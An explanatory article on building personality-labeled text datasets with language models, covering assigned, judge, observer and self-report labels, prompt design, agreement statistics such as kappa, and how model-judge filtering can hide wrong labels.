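# Trait-labeled text datasets written and checked by language models

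## What a trait label on a text claims

A trait-labeled text dataset is a collection of texts, each labeled with the personality it shows, such as high extraversion or low agreeableness. Researchers use these datasets to build and test software that infers personality from writing. For a long time, people wrote the texts, and the labels came from questionnaires the writers filled in or from strangers' impressions. Now that large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer a prompt) can write fluently, many researchers ask a model to write texts showing a given trait, use that trait as the label, and have a model check the result.

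The traits usually come from the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. It places a person on five scales, each running between two poles: extraversion (sociable and assertive versus reserved and shy), agreeableness (cooperative versus antagonistic), conscientiousness (self-disciplined versus careless), neuroticism (anxious versus calm) and openness to experience (intellectual and insightful versus unimaginative). Psychologists arrived at these five through factor analysis, a statistical method they used to find which descriptive adjectives go together (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007, *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*). A questionnaire measures a trait by adding up how far a person agrees with a series of statements, and the result is noisy. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), who reviewed 220 studies of automatic personality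 prediction in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, put the correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire, some weeks apart, at 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly.

The generator is the language model that writes the texts. In *Generate labeled training data using Prompt Programming and GPT-3*, Chen (2023) had 120 volunteers in Taiwan chat with twenty characters played by GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, from short descriptions. The disagreeable characters were "irritable, ruthless, suspicious, and inflexible". A trait classifier is a model that learns from labeled texts to predict a trait in new ones, and Chen trained several on the 25,000 examples from those chats. A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether, or how strongly, a text shows a trait. In *Controllable and explainable personality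 sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the judge's prompt includes a five-point rubric on which "I am definitely talkative" scores 5 and "I am very quiet" scores 1.

### Four labels for one text

A text can carry four labels, and they are evidence of different things. The assigned label is the trait and level that the prompt told the generator to express. It is evidence of the instruction, and would be the same if the generator had ignored it. The judge label is the level that a judge model reads in the finished text, which is evidence of how one model responds to the text under one prompt. The observer label is the level that human raters read without seeing the assigned label, which is evidence of their impression of the text. The self-report label is a human author's score on a personality questionnaire. It reflects how the author describes their own habits in general and is not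 based on the text.

Suppose a generator is prompted for low extraversion and writes: "Everyone came back to mine after the match and nobody left until two. I did the dishes alone afterwards, and that was the best part of the night." The assigned label is low, and the text follows the instruction, since its point is the pleasure of doing the dishes alone. A judge gives it 4 out of 5 for extraversion, because people who host a crowd until two in the morning tend to be sociable. Three human raters give it 2, 3 and 3, and one of them remarks that anybody might enjoy some quiet after a party. If a student had typed the same words in a writing exercise, her questionnaire might put her well above average for extraversion, because she has people over every week and was just tired that night. The four labels would then be low, high, middling and high, and none would be a mistake, because the first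 records what the generator was told to write, the next two record how the judge and the raters weighed the same details, and the last describes how the student usually behaves.

The example needed a second author because a generated text can't have a self-report label of its own. An essay that a student wrote for a psychology class has no assigned label, so only judge and observer labels can apply to both kinds of text. Of those two, only observer labels come from people. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, gives two tests for a judgment of personality: whether it agrees with other judgments, and whether it predicts behavior. Only the first test works for a generated text, because it has no author whose behavior anyone could record.

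In human data, observer and self-report labels differ considerably. Mairesse and colleagues used recordings of everyday conversation from 96 people, the speakers' own questionnaire scores, and ratings by strangers who had listened to the recordings. The frequency of anger words correlated at 0.37 with the listeners' ratings of extraversion and at −0.02 with the speakers' own. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of 31 samples by Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), found the same pattern. Counts of word categories explained 38.5% of the variance in observer-reported traits and 5.1% in self-reported ones. Of 260 possible associations between a trait and a word category, 20 appeared with both kinds of label. A classifier that predicts observer labels will therefore tend to look better than one that predicts self-reports, even if it has learned no more about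 the writers.

Knowing someone brings ratings of them closer to their self-ratings, but the two still differ. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, people's extraversion scores correlated at 0.83 with their own answers to another questionnaire and at 0.53 with their colleagues' ratings. Strangers can also do fairly well from text alone. In *Let me read your mind*, Holleran and Mehl (2008) had nine strangers rate 90 people from 20 minutes of stream-of-consciousness writing, in which people write whatever comes to mind, and the ratings were substantially accurate for all five traits. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the study, accuracy was somewhat lower for extraversion and openness. The result for extraversion is a little surprising, since the trait is easy to observe and raters usually agree on it, but Mairesse and colleagues also found it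 easy to detect in conversation and hard to detect in essays. So a label for the same trait can be well founded in one genre and close to guesswork in another.

Assigned labels fit their texts more closely, at least in capable models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) prompted models to write social media updates at nine levels of each trait, then scored the updates with a separate text-analysis tool. Instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 on average, depending on the model, though at only 0.47 for openness in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. The models also answered a questionnaire under the same prompts, and their answers correlated with the tool's scores at 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier data from people. Questionnaire scores are therefore much easier to infer from prompted text than from human text, which makes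 prompted text easy to learn from but a doubtful guide to how people write.

### The generation-labeling loop

In the generation-labeling loop, models supply the texts, the labels and the check on the labels. Projects differ in detail, but the full chain looks like this, with the points at which a person could enter it:

1. A researcher writes a prompt that names a trait and a pole. A psychologist could check that the wording describes the trait and not something near it, such as cheerfulness in place of extraversion.
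2. The generator writes a text, and the researcher stores the requested trait and pole as the assigned label. People could write some of the texts to the same instructions.
3. A judge reads each text, and the researcher discards those whose judge label contradicts the assigned label. Human raters who see neither label could read a random sample, including some of the discarded texts.
4. A trait classifier trains on most of the remaining texts, and the researcher scores it on the held-out split, the part that stays out of training. Texts by human authors could replace that split.
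5. The researcher runs a new judge on the same texts and counts how often it matches the assigned label. Observer labels could replace the assigned ones in this comparison.
6. The new judge, now "validated", scores other texts or filters the next dataset. Human raters could check it again on a sample of the new material.

If no person takes part in the chain, every label in it derives from the prompt in step 1 and from what models associate with the prompt's words. A judge that has the same wrong associations as the generator will pass texts it should reject.

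*Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) shows step 4 in practice. A GPT-5-class model wrote first-person sentences of at most 18 words for each of 30 facets, the narrower traits (such as assertiveness) into which some questionnaires divide the Big Five. In the last of three validation steps, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the facets apart. On a held-out split it reached a macro-F1 of 78.4%, an average over the facets that penalizes both missed and false detections, and only 6.2% of its errors assigned a sentence to a facet of a different Big Five trait. The researchers took this as a sign that the sentences generally match their intended facets. The result shows that the generator wrote differently for different prompts, but it doesn't measure whether a human reader would find the "assertive" sentences assertive.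 The classifier would have scored just as well if all of those sentences had used the same stock phrase.

Adding human ratings need not take much work. For *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote both the sentences and their labels, which rate dominance and warmth from −5 to 5. The researchers noticed that it favored sentences with an obvious tendency, whereas real conversations are full of replies like "Okay". They therefore evaluated their models on 109 doctor-patient messages that were more realistic, using the median rating of three experts with a background in psychology as the target.

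### Scarce human data and the Essays dataset

Synthetic text is attractive because human annotation is slow and needs many people, which is why Chen tried GPT-3, and because text that comes with questionnaire scores is hard to get. More than 40% of the studies that Novikov and colleagues reviewed involved collecting new data, and much of the field's data is private. The largest collection, myPersonality, held Facebook data from millions of volunteers who had taken personality tests, but its owners stopped sharing it with other researchers in 2018. Openly available datasets tend to be small, like the set of 250 Facebook users released from myPersonality for a workshop, or to have only Myers-Briggs labels. Myers-Briggs is a scheme popular online that sorts people into categories and has much less research behind it.

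Some researchers acknowledge that their model-written data is a substitute for human data. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes the ideal as a human population that answers a Big Five questionnaire and explains its answers, but instead has Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer on behalf of 406 fictional characters. Floroiu (2024) cites the shortage of psychometric datasets as the reason for creating *Big5PersonalityEssays*, a set of about 400 short essays written by GPT-4-turbo, each labeled high or low on every trait.

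Floroiu showed the generator examples from Essays, the usual human-written reference dataset in this field. *HyperPersona* (2026) still uses it as its benchmark. Researchers attribute the collection to the psychologists Pennebaker and King. Students wrote whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes and rated themselves on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. The standard version contains 2,468 essays, which average 672 words according to *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior* (2022).

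The dataset is a standard reference, but accounts of its history conflict. *TxPI-u* (2018) describes an original core of essays from about 1,200 psychology students, to which Mairesse and colleagues added essays written up to 2004. Novikov and colleagues point out that the dates in the data do not match those in the 1999 article usually cited for it. Papers also disagree on how many people wrote the essays. *HyperPersona* reports just over 1,200 students, while *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a different author for each of the 2,348 essays in its copy. The number of writers matters for testing because, if one student's essays appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognizing the student.

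"High" can mean different things in different datasets. Researchers commonly split the questionnaire scores in Essays at the median, so "high extraversion" there means that a student scored above the median, perhaps only slightly. In Chen's prompts, it meant "sociable, talkative, assertive, and active". A judge can agree with one of these labels and disagree with the other simply because they define "high" differently.

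### Which label each use needs

Training a trait classifier is the use that best tolerates imperfect labels. Assigned labels can be enough for training if the test set has the kind of labels the classifier is supposed to predict. Those are self-reports if it should estimate what authors would score, and observer labels if it should estimate how readers see them. Chen trained on assigned labels and had four annotators rate the test messages. No label fits some of these messages, such as a real one that read, "I love meat. I eat lots of meat!"

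Testing a judge places stricter requirements on the reference labels, because any error in them counts for or against the judge. They have to come from outside the loop of models that write and check the texts. Testing whether a judge can identify the traits shown in a text requires observer labels. *PsyCoT* (2023), which has a model work through a questionnaire before it answers, and *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) both used the self-report labels in the Essays dataset, so they tested the harder claim that a model can infer an author's self-reported score from a single text.

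A third group of researchers wants to elicit a trait in a model, for example by making a chatbot write as an extravert would. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* used Gemini 3 Pro to write pairs of texts at opposite poles of a trait, then used the pairs to train a model toward one pole and away from the other. Assigned labels are enough to set up this contrast, but finding out whether the trained model comes across as extraverted requires observer labels on its output. The prompt to Gemini began "I am building a dataset for detecting [TRAIT] in text", although the texts were used for elicitation. The difference matters because an exaggerated text may be good training data for a chatbot but bad for a classifier that has to handle ordinary people's writing.

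To estimate how common a trait is, a researcher needs self-report or observer labels on a random sample of people or their texts. Assigned labels can't be used for this, because whoever wrote the prompts chose the proportions. Floroiu chose the labels, but suggests that the 55.4% of essays labeled high in agreeableness could reflect a bias in how people see themselves or each other. *HyperPersona* similarly takes the 1,310 high and 1,157 low agreeableness labels in Essays as a sign of a cooperative and trusting population. If those labels come from a median split, about half of any group would be labeled high, regardless of how cooperative the group was.

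### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Whatever the use, the check comes down to comparing two columns of labels. Suppose that human raters and a judge each label 100 texts as high or low in extraversion:

| | Raters: high | Raters: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: high | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Judge: low | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the judge and the label agree, which here is (76 + 6) / 100, or 82%. That is only two points higher than the 80% a judge would reach by calling every text high without reading any. This judge called 14 of the 20 low texts high.

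Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The raters say "high" 80% of the time and the judge 90%, so if their answers were independent, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the texts. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level divided by the most possible beyond it: (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that always answers "high" would get 0.

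Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the table above it is 0.33. It is more informative when labels have several levels, but it ignores a constant shift. If raters give four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge ranks the texts correctly but overstates the trait in every one, so the correlation is 1 and the accuracy is zero.

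Whether a correlation is good depends on the kind of label it is measured against. Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit for correlations between predicted and self-reported traits at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. A judge that reaches 0.45 against questionnaire scores is therefore close to the best that their review found credible. The same correlation with observer labels would be less impressive, at least where raters agree as well as the listeners to the conversation recordings did (their ratings had an average reliability of 0.84).

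## Writing trait-labeled texts with a model

An assigned label records the instruction given to the model, so a generated dataset can be no more precise than the instructions behind it. Working out what disagreeable people do, in which situations and how strongly, takes much longer than asking a model to "be disagreeable", and researchers vary a lot in how much of this work they leave to the model.

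### From a trait to a finished text

Writing trait-labeled texts starts with defining the trait. To build its dataset, *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* summarizes the facet definitions in the NEO Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with six facets per trait, and adds some typical items. Other papers give the generator a short list of adjectives, and two lists for the same end of a trait can describe quite different people. Chen's disagreeable characters were ruthless and suspicious, while *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* defines low agreeableness as "critical, skeptical, competitive, blunt, challenges others". The same paper lists "confident" under low neuroticism, although confidence is also part of assertiveness, a facet of extraversion. A generator that follows this definition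 may write calm texts that also sound extraverted, but they won't be labeled as extraverted.

The next step is to turn the definition into behavior. Readers can't see antagonism itself in a text, only behavior such as refusing to lend a classmate notes. For the facet-level dataset, researchers extracted a small set of these behavioral cues for each pole of each facet. Working by facet also helps with coverage, since texts about extraversion could otherwise all be about parties. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) likewise spreads its 500 pairs of contrasting reactions per trait evenly over the trait's six facets.

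A cue can appear only in a situation that allows it. Chen's volunteers chatted with each character for ten turns about whatever they liked. The best classifier trained on the chats reached 82% accuracy on generated messages for agreeableness but only 55% for conscientiousness, possibly because small talk offers many chances to be rude and few to be disorganized. Later projects choose situations to suit the trait. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had pairs of model-played characters talk about ten topics, two per trait: travel and music for openness, daily habits and personal goals for conscientiousness, making friends and social events for extraversion, a stranger in need and a disagreement with a friend for agreeableness, and a setback and a stressful deadline for neuroticism. For *From Representations to Behaviors*, Alibaba's Qwen3 model went through 100 categories of situation and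 identified the facets each could bring out. It found 33 of the categories suitable for extraversion.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, set three conditions for a usable scenario. People at opposite poles of the trait should react to it differently, it should mention neither pole, and it should not itself call for one kind of reaction. If a scenario failed, they generated a replacement, up to three times, before dropping it. A stranger in need, one of the agreeableness topics in *FATE-5*, comes close to failing the last condition, because most people would help, or at least say they would. A neighbor who asks for a third favor in one week would probably better separate agreeable people from disagreeable ones.

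Experts can help design the situations without writing every text. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), experts drafted short sketches covering different stages of life and kinds of situation, and a model expanded each sketch into a full scenario. The output also named the traits the scenario tested, usually one to three, and described how a person at an extreme of each would typically react. For *The Company You Keep* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 127 prompts in which a user describes narcissistic, manipulative or callous behavior and looks for approval. A domain expert revised them and outlined scenarios for 65 more, bringing the total to 192, because the model had largely missed behaviors such as gaslighting and digital manipulation.

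The researcher then sets the level of the trait and generates the texts. Text length should be decided separately, because a classifier can use it as a clue to the trait if, for example, anxious texts run longer than calm ones. The 18-word limit in the facet-level dataset removes most of that clue, but it also leaves little room for people to show their personality.

The last step is to remove duplicates. In *A Data Set of Synthetic Utterances for Computational Personality Analysis*, Neuman and Cohen (2024) went from 5,000 utterances to 4,972. GPT-4 therefore rarely repeated an utterance word for word, but the utterances may still lack variety, since two texts can tell the same story in different words. Floroiu tried to prevent repetition during generation by starting a fresh prompt after every 60 essays. This removes the earlier essays from the model's context, so it may also make the model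 more likely to reuse the stories it tends to produce.

### Labels fixed before or written with the text

A researcher can choose a label and ask the model for a matching text, or have the model produce both. Choosing the label first lets the researcher control how many texts each label gets and count how often the text doesn't match its label. A label that the model writes along with its text is closer to a label from a judge model that was given the intended trait in advance.

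Floroiu set five labels by hand for each character, then instructed GPT-4-turbo to write as that character and to return a label for every trait along with the text. He doesn't report comparing the requested and returned labels, which would have been an easy check on whether the model had followed the instructions. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* used GPT-4.1 both to define the labels and to write the texts. The model first wrote a standardized description of every level of dominance and warmth from −5 to 5, then wrote sentences to fit the descriptions. Eleven levels on each scale give 121 combinations, so the 1,210 sentences with both labels would come to ten per combination.

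Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied the label-first method on a large scale in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They wanted to find out what views and personality traits language models claim to have, which required far more test questions than they could afford to have people write. They produced 154 datasets, most of them about personas, including all of the Big Five traits. For each persona, they prompted a model for statements that a person with the trait would agree with and statements that the person would disagree with, and labeled each statement by which kind they had requested. They then turned each statement into a yes-or-no question about whether the tested model would say such a thing.

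They also used a model to filter the statements. It estimated how likely a person with the trait would be to agree with each statement, and the researchers kept those for which the estimate clearly supported the label, balancing the two sides. Crowdworkers then rated samples from the datasets as highly relevant to the behavior in question and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, in some cases more often than with the labels of comparable datasets written by people.

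This is good evidence that models can write clear questionnaire items, but weaker evidence that they can write reliable trait-labeled texts. The filter had already removed statements with doubtful labels before the crowdworkers judged the rest, so high agreement was to be expected. Items such as "I trust people until they give me a reason not to" also state the trait directly, so a reader only has to recognize it, whereas in a text that shows a trait, the reader has to infer it from what someone does. A judge that performs well on items like these could still do poorly on the story of the student who washed up alone after the party.

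### Two poles or graded levels

Most datasets contain text written to show a trait at its high or low pole. This makes the contrast clear and lets the model write matched pairs. For each scenario in the facet-level dataset, the model wrote one sentence that expressed the facet and a second that reversed the behavior but kept the context, with as few changes as possible. This produced 250 sentences per pole for each of 30 facets, or 15,000 in total. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, such as a group project or awkward feedback, so a classifier can't separate them by topic.

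Most people are somewhere in the middle, as Floroiu himself notes, so a classifier trained only on the extremes has no examples of ordinary scores. Cho and colleagues faced this problem when they needed training data for a model whose traits could take any value from 0 to 100. They took about 30,000 examples from *Big5-Chat* (2024), in which one trait is high or low and the rest are neutral, and added about 16,000 Reddit comments by people whose Big Five scores were known. In their view, the generated dialogues had clear trait signals but coarse labels, while the Reddit data had finer labels from a real population. However, the Reddit labels are self-reports, so any single comment may not reflect the trait.

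Another option is to put a score for each trait in the prompt. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, gave models a definition of each trait, a description of the behavior that goes with it, and a score. They raised one trait in steps of ten from 0 to 90, kept the others at 50, and had the model fill in a questionnaire each time. Requested and measured levels generally correlated above 0.85, but in some cases the correlation depended on how the prompt described the trait. For openness in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, it was 0.49 with a short general description and rose to 0.82 when the prompt described the trait's facets.

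These figures come from questionnaires, and the models did much worse in conversation. Cho and colleagues tested the same kind of prompt in dialogues between two characters with random scores. Three model judges picked the character with the higher score 64% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 51% for OLMo 2 13B, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters did better on the Llama dialogues, at 73%. Some of the random scores must have been close together, which would make even well-written characters hard to tell apart, but that can't fully explain the drop from 0.85 to near-guessing. Evidently, a model can match a score like "extraversion: 70" much more easily in questionnaire answers than in the way a character talks.

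Cho and Cheong used a scale of 10 instead of 100 for their own dialogues because they found that it reflected the intended intensity most accurately. Graded labels on generated texts seem to give only a rough order. A text labeled 70 probably shows more of the trait than one labeled 30, but is unlikely to be distinguishable from one labeled 65. Three levels with a written description of each, like the low, medium and high severity in *The Company You Keep*, may be about as fine a scale as the texts can support.

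### Naming the trait or describing the behavior

The generator can receive the name of the trait, or only the behavior that the researcher wants to see. Here is a specification for low agreeableness that uses the name:

> Write a message of 40 to 60 words from someone low in agreeableness to a colleague who has asked for help with a report due tomorrow.

And here is one that doesn't:

> Write a message of 40 to 60 words from an office worker to a colleague who has asked for help with a report that is due tomorrow. The writer has a free hour but would rather use it to get ahead with their own work, and refuses without apologizing or suggesting anyone else. The writer thinks the colleague should have started earlier and says so once. Do not use insults or words that describe anyone's character.

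A model might answer the version with the trait word like this: "Not my problem. You've had three weeks to do this and you come crying to me the night before? Some of us actually do our jobs around here. Figure it out yourself, and next time think twice before you waste my time with your bad planning." It might answer the version without it like this: "No, I'm keeping this afternoon for the budget. I've got an hour spare and I want to get ahead while the office is quiet. You've had the brief since the 3rd, so I'd have expected most of the report to be there by now. I'm leaving at five."

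Almost any reader would call the writer of the angry message disagreeable, so the label is hard to dispute. But the researcher asked for low agreeableness and got contempt, because the trait's name alone let the generator default to the strongest thing it associates with the trait. A classifier trained on a thousand such messages will learn to detect anger rather than low agreeableness. The label on the calmer message is easier to dispute, since some readers will see a person who is merely good at protecting their time. The specification gives the writer a free hour because a busy person's refusal would reveal little about their character.

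Leaving out the trait's name also narrows coverage. Across a hundred runs, the version with the trait word might produce suspicion, boasting and stinginess as well as anger, whereas the version without it will produce a hundred refusals, and a classifier could learn that "no" means low agreeableness. The remedy is to write many behavioral specifications that cover all the facets, along with counterparts for the high pole in the same situations. In this example, a cooperative colleague would have to answer the same request, and a disagreeable one would sometimes have to agree grudgingly. This takes work, but it lets a psychologist object to individual lines of a specification, which isn't possible when the definition is whatever the model associates with a word.

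Names of unpleasant traits can also stop a model from answering. Geng and colleagues ran into this when they asked Qwen 2.5 7B to act out hundreds of traits, and they avoided it by adding a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". They used the texts to study how the model represents traits internally, and compared the pattern with how people rate fictional characters. On the 220 traits they could test both ways, the two patterns correlated at 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without, so the names helped but weren't essential. Using a famous character is riskier in a labeled dataset than in their study, which averaged over five characters per pole. A text written as Baelish may contain scheming courtiers as well as cunning, and the label doesn't indicate which of them a classifier should detect.

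### Personas, human examples and several generators

Texts written from the same prompt tend to be alike. Chen gave GPT-3 one description for each pole of a trait and changed only the character's gender. Chen later suggested that many different prompts per trait might have worked better. Most of the variety in that dataset probably came from the 120 volunteers, who brought their own subjects to the chats.

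Neuman and Cohen replaced the volunteers with invented speakers. They used five personality types from the psychodynamic approach, a tradition in clinical psychology that explains personality through inner conflicts and people's defenses against them: depressive, obsessive, paranoid, narcissistic and antisocial psychopathic. They expected that asking directly for, say, narcissistic remarks would produce caricatures, so they first had GPT-4 invent 100 American speakers who differed in gender, age, cultural identity, class, education, family, profession and personal identity. GPT-4 then wrote five utterances for each speaker and type, guided by a description of the type and an instruction to reflect the speaker's dialect, slang and interests. This would give 2,500 utterances, but they report 5,000, so they presumably ran it more than once.

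The personas change how a trait looks. As an 84-year-old farmer's widow, the narcissist boasts of turning heads at local dances, a boast that would not suit a chief executive. But the persona also describes the widow as African American and low class, and because the prompt asked for dialect, she says "them young folks" and "ain't". The method may replace a caricature of narcissists with a caricature of elderly Black women, and researchers who use personas should check for both.

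Floroiu used human writing instead. He opened each session with three labeled student essays from the Essays dataset and added another after every nine generated essays. By that schedule, some sixty student essays went into the prompts for about 400 generated ones. Examples like these can teach a model the rhythm of unpolished writing, which is hard to describe in an instruction. The labels may mislead the model, however, since an essay labeled high in extraversion may show no sign of it. Floroiu also asked for an account of a day in the character's life instead of a stream of consciousness. Anyone who uses human examples should also record which ones and keep them out of the test data, because the generated training set may contain near-copies of them.

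Every model has its own habits, so if one model writes all the texts, a classifier may learn how that model expresses anxiety. Using several generators addresses this problem, which varied prompts can't solve. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Arabic-focused Jais. Each wrote 100 Arabic texts for each Big Five trait, with a target length equal to the median of the human texts used for comparison. The equal numbers are important because if GPT-4o had written most of the neurotic texts and Jais most of the calm ones, a classifier could have scored well by telling the two models apart. A design like this also lets a researcher train on five generators and test on the sixth, which is a harder test than an ordinary held-out split but still includes no human writing.

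Using more generators won't help where they all have the same weakness. In the English dialogues of *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), asking for a trait clearly raised openness and neuroticism but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. This is probably because chatbots are helpful and orderly by default, which leaves little room to raise those two traits. Cho and Cheong, however, found that neuroticism was the trait expressed least well under every prompting method they tried, which they attributed to safety training that discourages anxious or angry output. The two results may be compatible, because a trait that starts very low can rise a long way and still fall short of the requested level. The same word in a prompt, such as "very", therefore won't make all five traits equally strong in the text.

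### Balanced or population-like labels

Floroiu kept the labels for all five traits close to an even split, and the strongest correlation between any two traits was 0.19. He presents the balance as a sign of quality, and it is useful for training a classifier because it provides enough examples of both ends of each trait.

A balanced dataset gives a poor idea of how a classifier will do on real people, few of whom are near the ends of the scale. If a trait follows a bell curve, only about 23 people in 1,000 score more than two standard deviations above the mean. One response is to give the generator trait scores in the proportions found in the population. Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Systematic Bias in LLM-Generated Dialogues Using Big Five Personality Traits*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The traits in the resulting dialogues deviated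 systematically from the requested distribution, particularly at the extremes, and they suspect that the model's training and alignment are to blame. (Alignment here means the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive.)

*The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a similar effect in personas that models wrote from people's questionnaire scores. Overall, the personas' scores stayed close to those of the source population. But when the researchers set neuroticism or psychoticism (a trait covering coldness and aggression, from an older questionnaire) to the maximum, the models tended to soften the trait.

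To fix the deviations, Sparrenberg and colleagues rescale the trait values before they put them in the prompt. For example, if a request for 90 on a 100-point scale produces a dialogue that measures 76, a researcher who wants a 76 would ask for 90. According to the paper, this brings the dialogues closer to the expected distribution. Two limits follow from how the method works. It can't reach a level that the generator never produces, so if a request for 100 yields 80 at most, no rescaling will create a 95. It also depends on the tool that measures the dialogues. If that tool underrates strong traits, the correction will make the texts too extreme, even though the measured distribution will look right.

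Another approach bases personas on real people's writing. For *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), a model summarized people's long online posts into personas and then answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each persona, so that the researchers could align the distribution of answers with that of human respondents. This can produce realistic proportions and combinations of traits, but texts written from the personas may not match even when the questionnaire answers do, as the dialogues in *FATE-5* showed.

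A researcher can train on balanced labels, then either test on texts whose labels roughly match the population's proportions or reweight the results of a balanced test to the proportions expected in use. Both options require the dataset to include each text's prompt and the trait level requested in it, not only a "high" or "low" label.

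## Filtering and checking the texts with a model

Because generators don't always follow the prompt, many researchers use a judge to score the finished texts, then keep only those whose scores fall on the right side of a threshold. For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) needed responses from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, that showed traits such as empathy or their opposites. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses prompted to show the trait if they scored above 50, and responses prompted to show the opposite if they scored below 50.

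Geng and colleagues used the same judge but kept only responses that scored below 30 or above 70, depending on the pole they had asked for. They also refined the score by averaging all the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each as its answer. If the judge puts 60% on an answer of 80 and 40% on an answer of 60, the score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72, which is just above the upper threshold.

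Filtering makes a common measure of quality, the agreement between judge labels and assigned labels, meaningless. If a text is kept only when the two labels match, agreement in the kept set is 100%, even if the judge's scores were random. Running the same judge again on the kept texts adds little, since it will mostly give the same labels. Agreement before filtering does depend on the judge's scores, but it can also mislead.

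### How 90% agreement can hide wrong labels

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts, and human raters find the assigned label in 800 of them. The judge passes 760 of those 800, but also 140 of the other 200:

| | Raters: label shown | Raters: label not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: keep | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Judge: discard | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the assigned label on 900 of the 1,000 texts (90%). But 140 of the 900 kept texts (15.6%) have the wrong label, which is not much better than the 20% in the unfiltered set.

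The problem is the judge's false acceptance rate, which is the share it passes of the texts that don't show their label according to human raters. Here it is 140 / 200, or 70%. A judge that passed the same 760 good texts but only 20% of the bad ones would keep 800 texts, of which 40, or 5%, would be wrong. The second judge is better, but it agrees with the assigned label on only 80% of the original texts, while a judge that passed everything would agree on 100%. A researcher who chooses the judge with the highest agreement may therefore choose the most lenient one.

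The calculation works for any dataset. Let *p* be the share of generated texts that show their label, *r* the share of those that the judge passes, and *f* the false acceptance rate. The share of wrong labels among the kept texts is then

(1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

In the first example, this is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.90. If *r* and *f* are equal, the result is 1 − *p*, so the filter shrinks the dataset without making it cleaner.

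All three quantities require human ratings, which supply the columns of the table. The judge's output gives only the totals on the right, 900 kept and 100 discarded. A perfect judge would produce the same totals if 900 of the texts were good.

A false acceptance rate of 70% is plausible because some of the 200 bad texts are much harder to catch than others. Almost any judge will reject obvious failures, such as a refusal to write the text or a cheerful message where the prompt asked for an anxious one. Other errors look correct to a model. If both the generator and the judge associate low agreeableness with contempt, the judge will pass contemptuous texts however many it reads. The errors that survive a filter are therefore likely to resemble each other, and a classifier can learn them as if they were part of the trait.

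### The good texts a filter discards

The judge in the example also rejected 40 of the 800 good texts, and this 5% is probably not a random sample. A judge gives middling scores to texts that show the trait subtly or in an unusual way, such as the calm refusal to help with a colleague's report, or the student who enjoyed doing the dishes alone after a party. If there are 80 such texts among the 800 and all 40 rejected texts are among them, the filter has removed half of them. The remaining texts are more uniform, so a classifier can learn from them more easily but will be less prepared for the way most people write.

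A stricter threshold makes this worse and may not improve the results much. Geng and colleagues tried keeping only responses that scored below 20 or above 80, then only those below 10 or above 90. The strictest version left enough responses for only 112 of their 385 traits. For those 112, the correlation between how the model and people relate traits to each other was 0.864 with the original thresholds, 0.865 with the middle ones and 0.850 with the strictest. They couldn't test looser thresholds because they had saved the model's internal activity only for responses that passed the original filter, so it is unknown whether the discarded responses would have helped or hurt. Keeping rejected texts and their scores takes almost no extra resources and would let others find out.

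Filters can also remove some labels much more than others. Geng and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten responses passed for each pole. When the prompt gave just the trait word, 255 of 402 traits met this requirement, compared with 385 when it also named a fictional character. Of the 54 traits with a morally bad pole, 18 had too few passing responses for that pole when the prompt gave just the trait word. This happened because the generator tended not to act out the harmful pole, so a more lenient judge would not have solved the problem. A dataset filtered this way may end up with far more kind people than cruel ones even though the researcher asked for equal numbers. Pass rates for each trait and pole would show this imbalance, but an overall pass rate would not.

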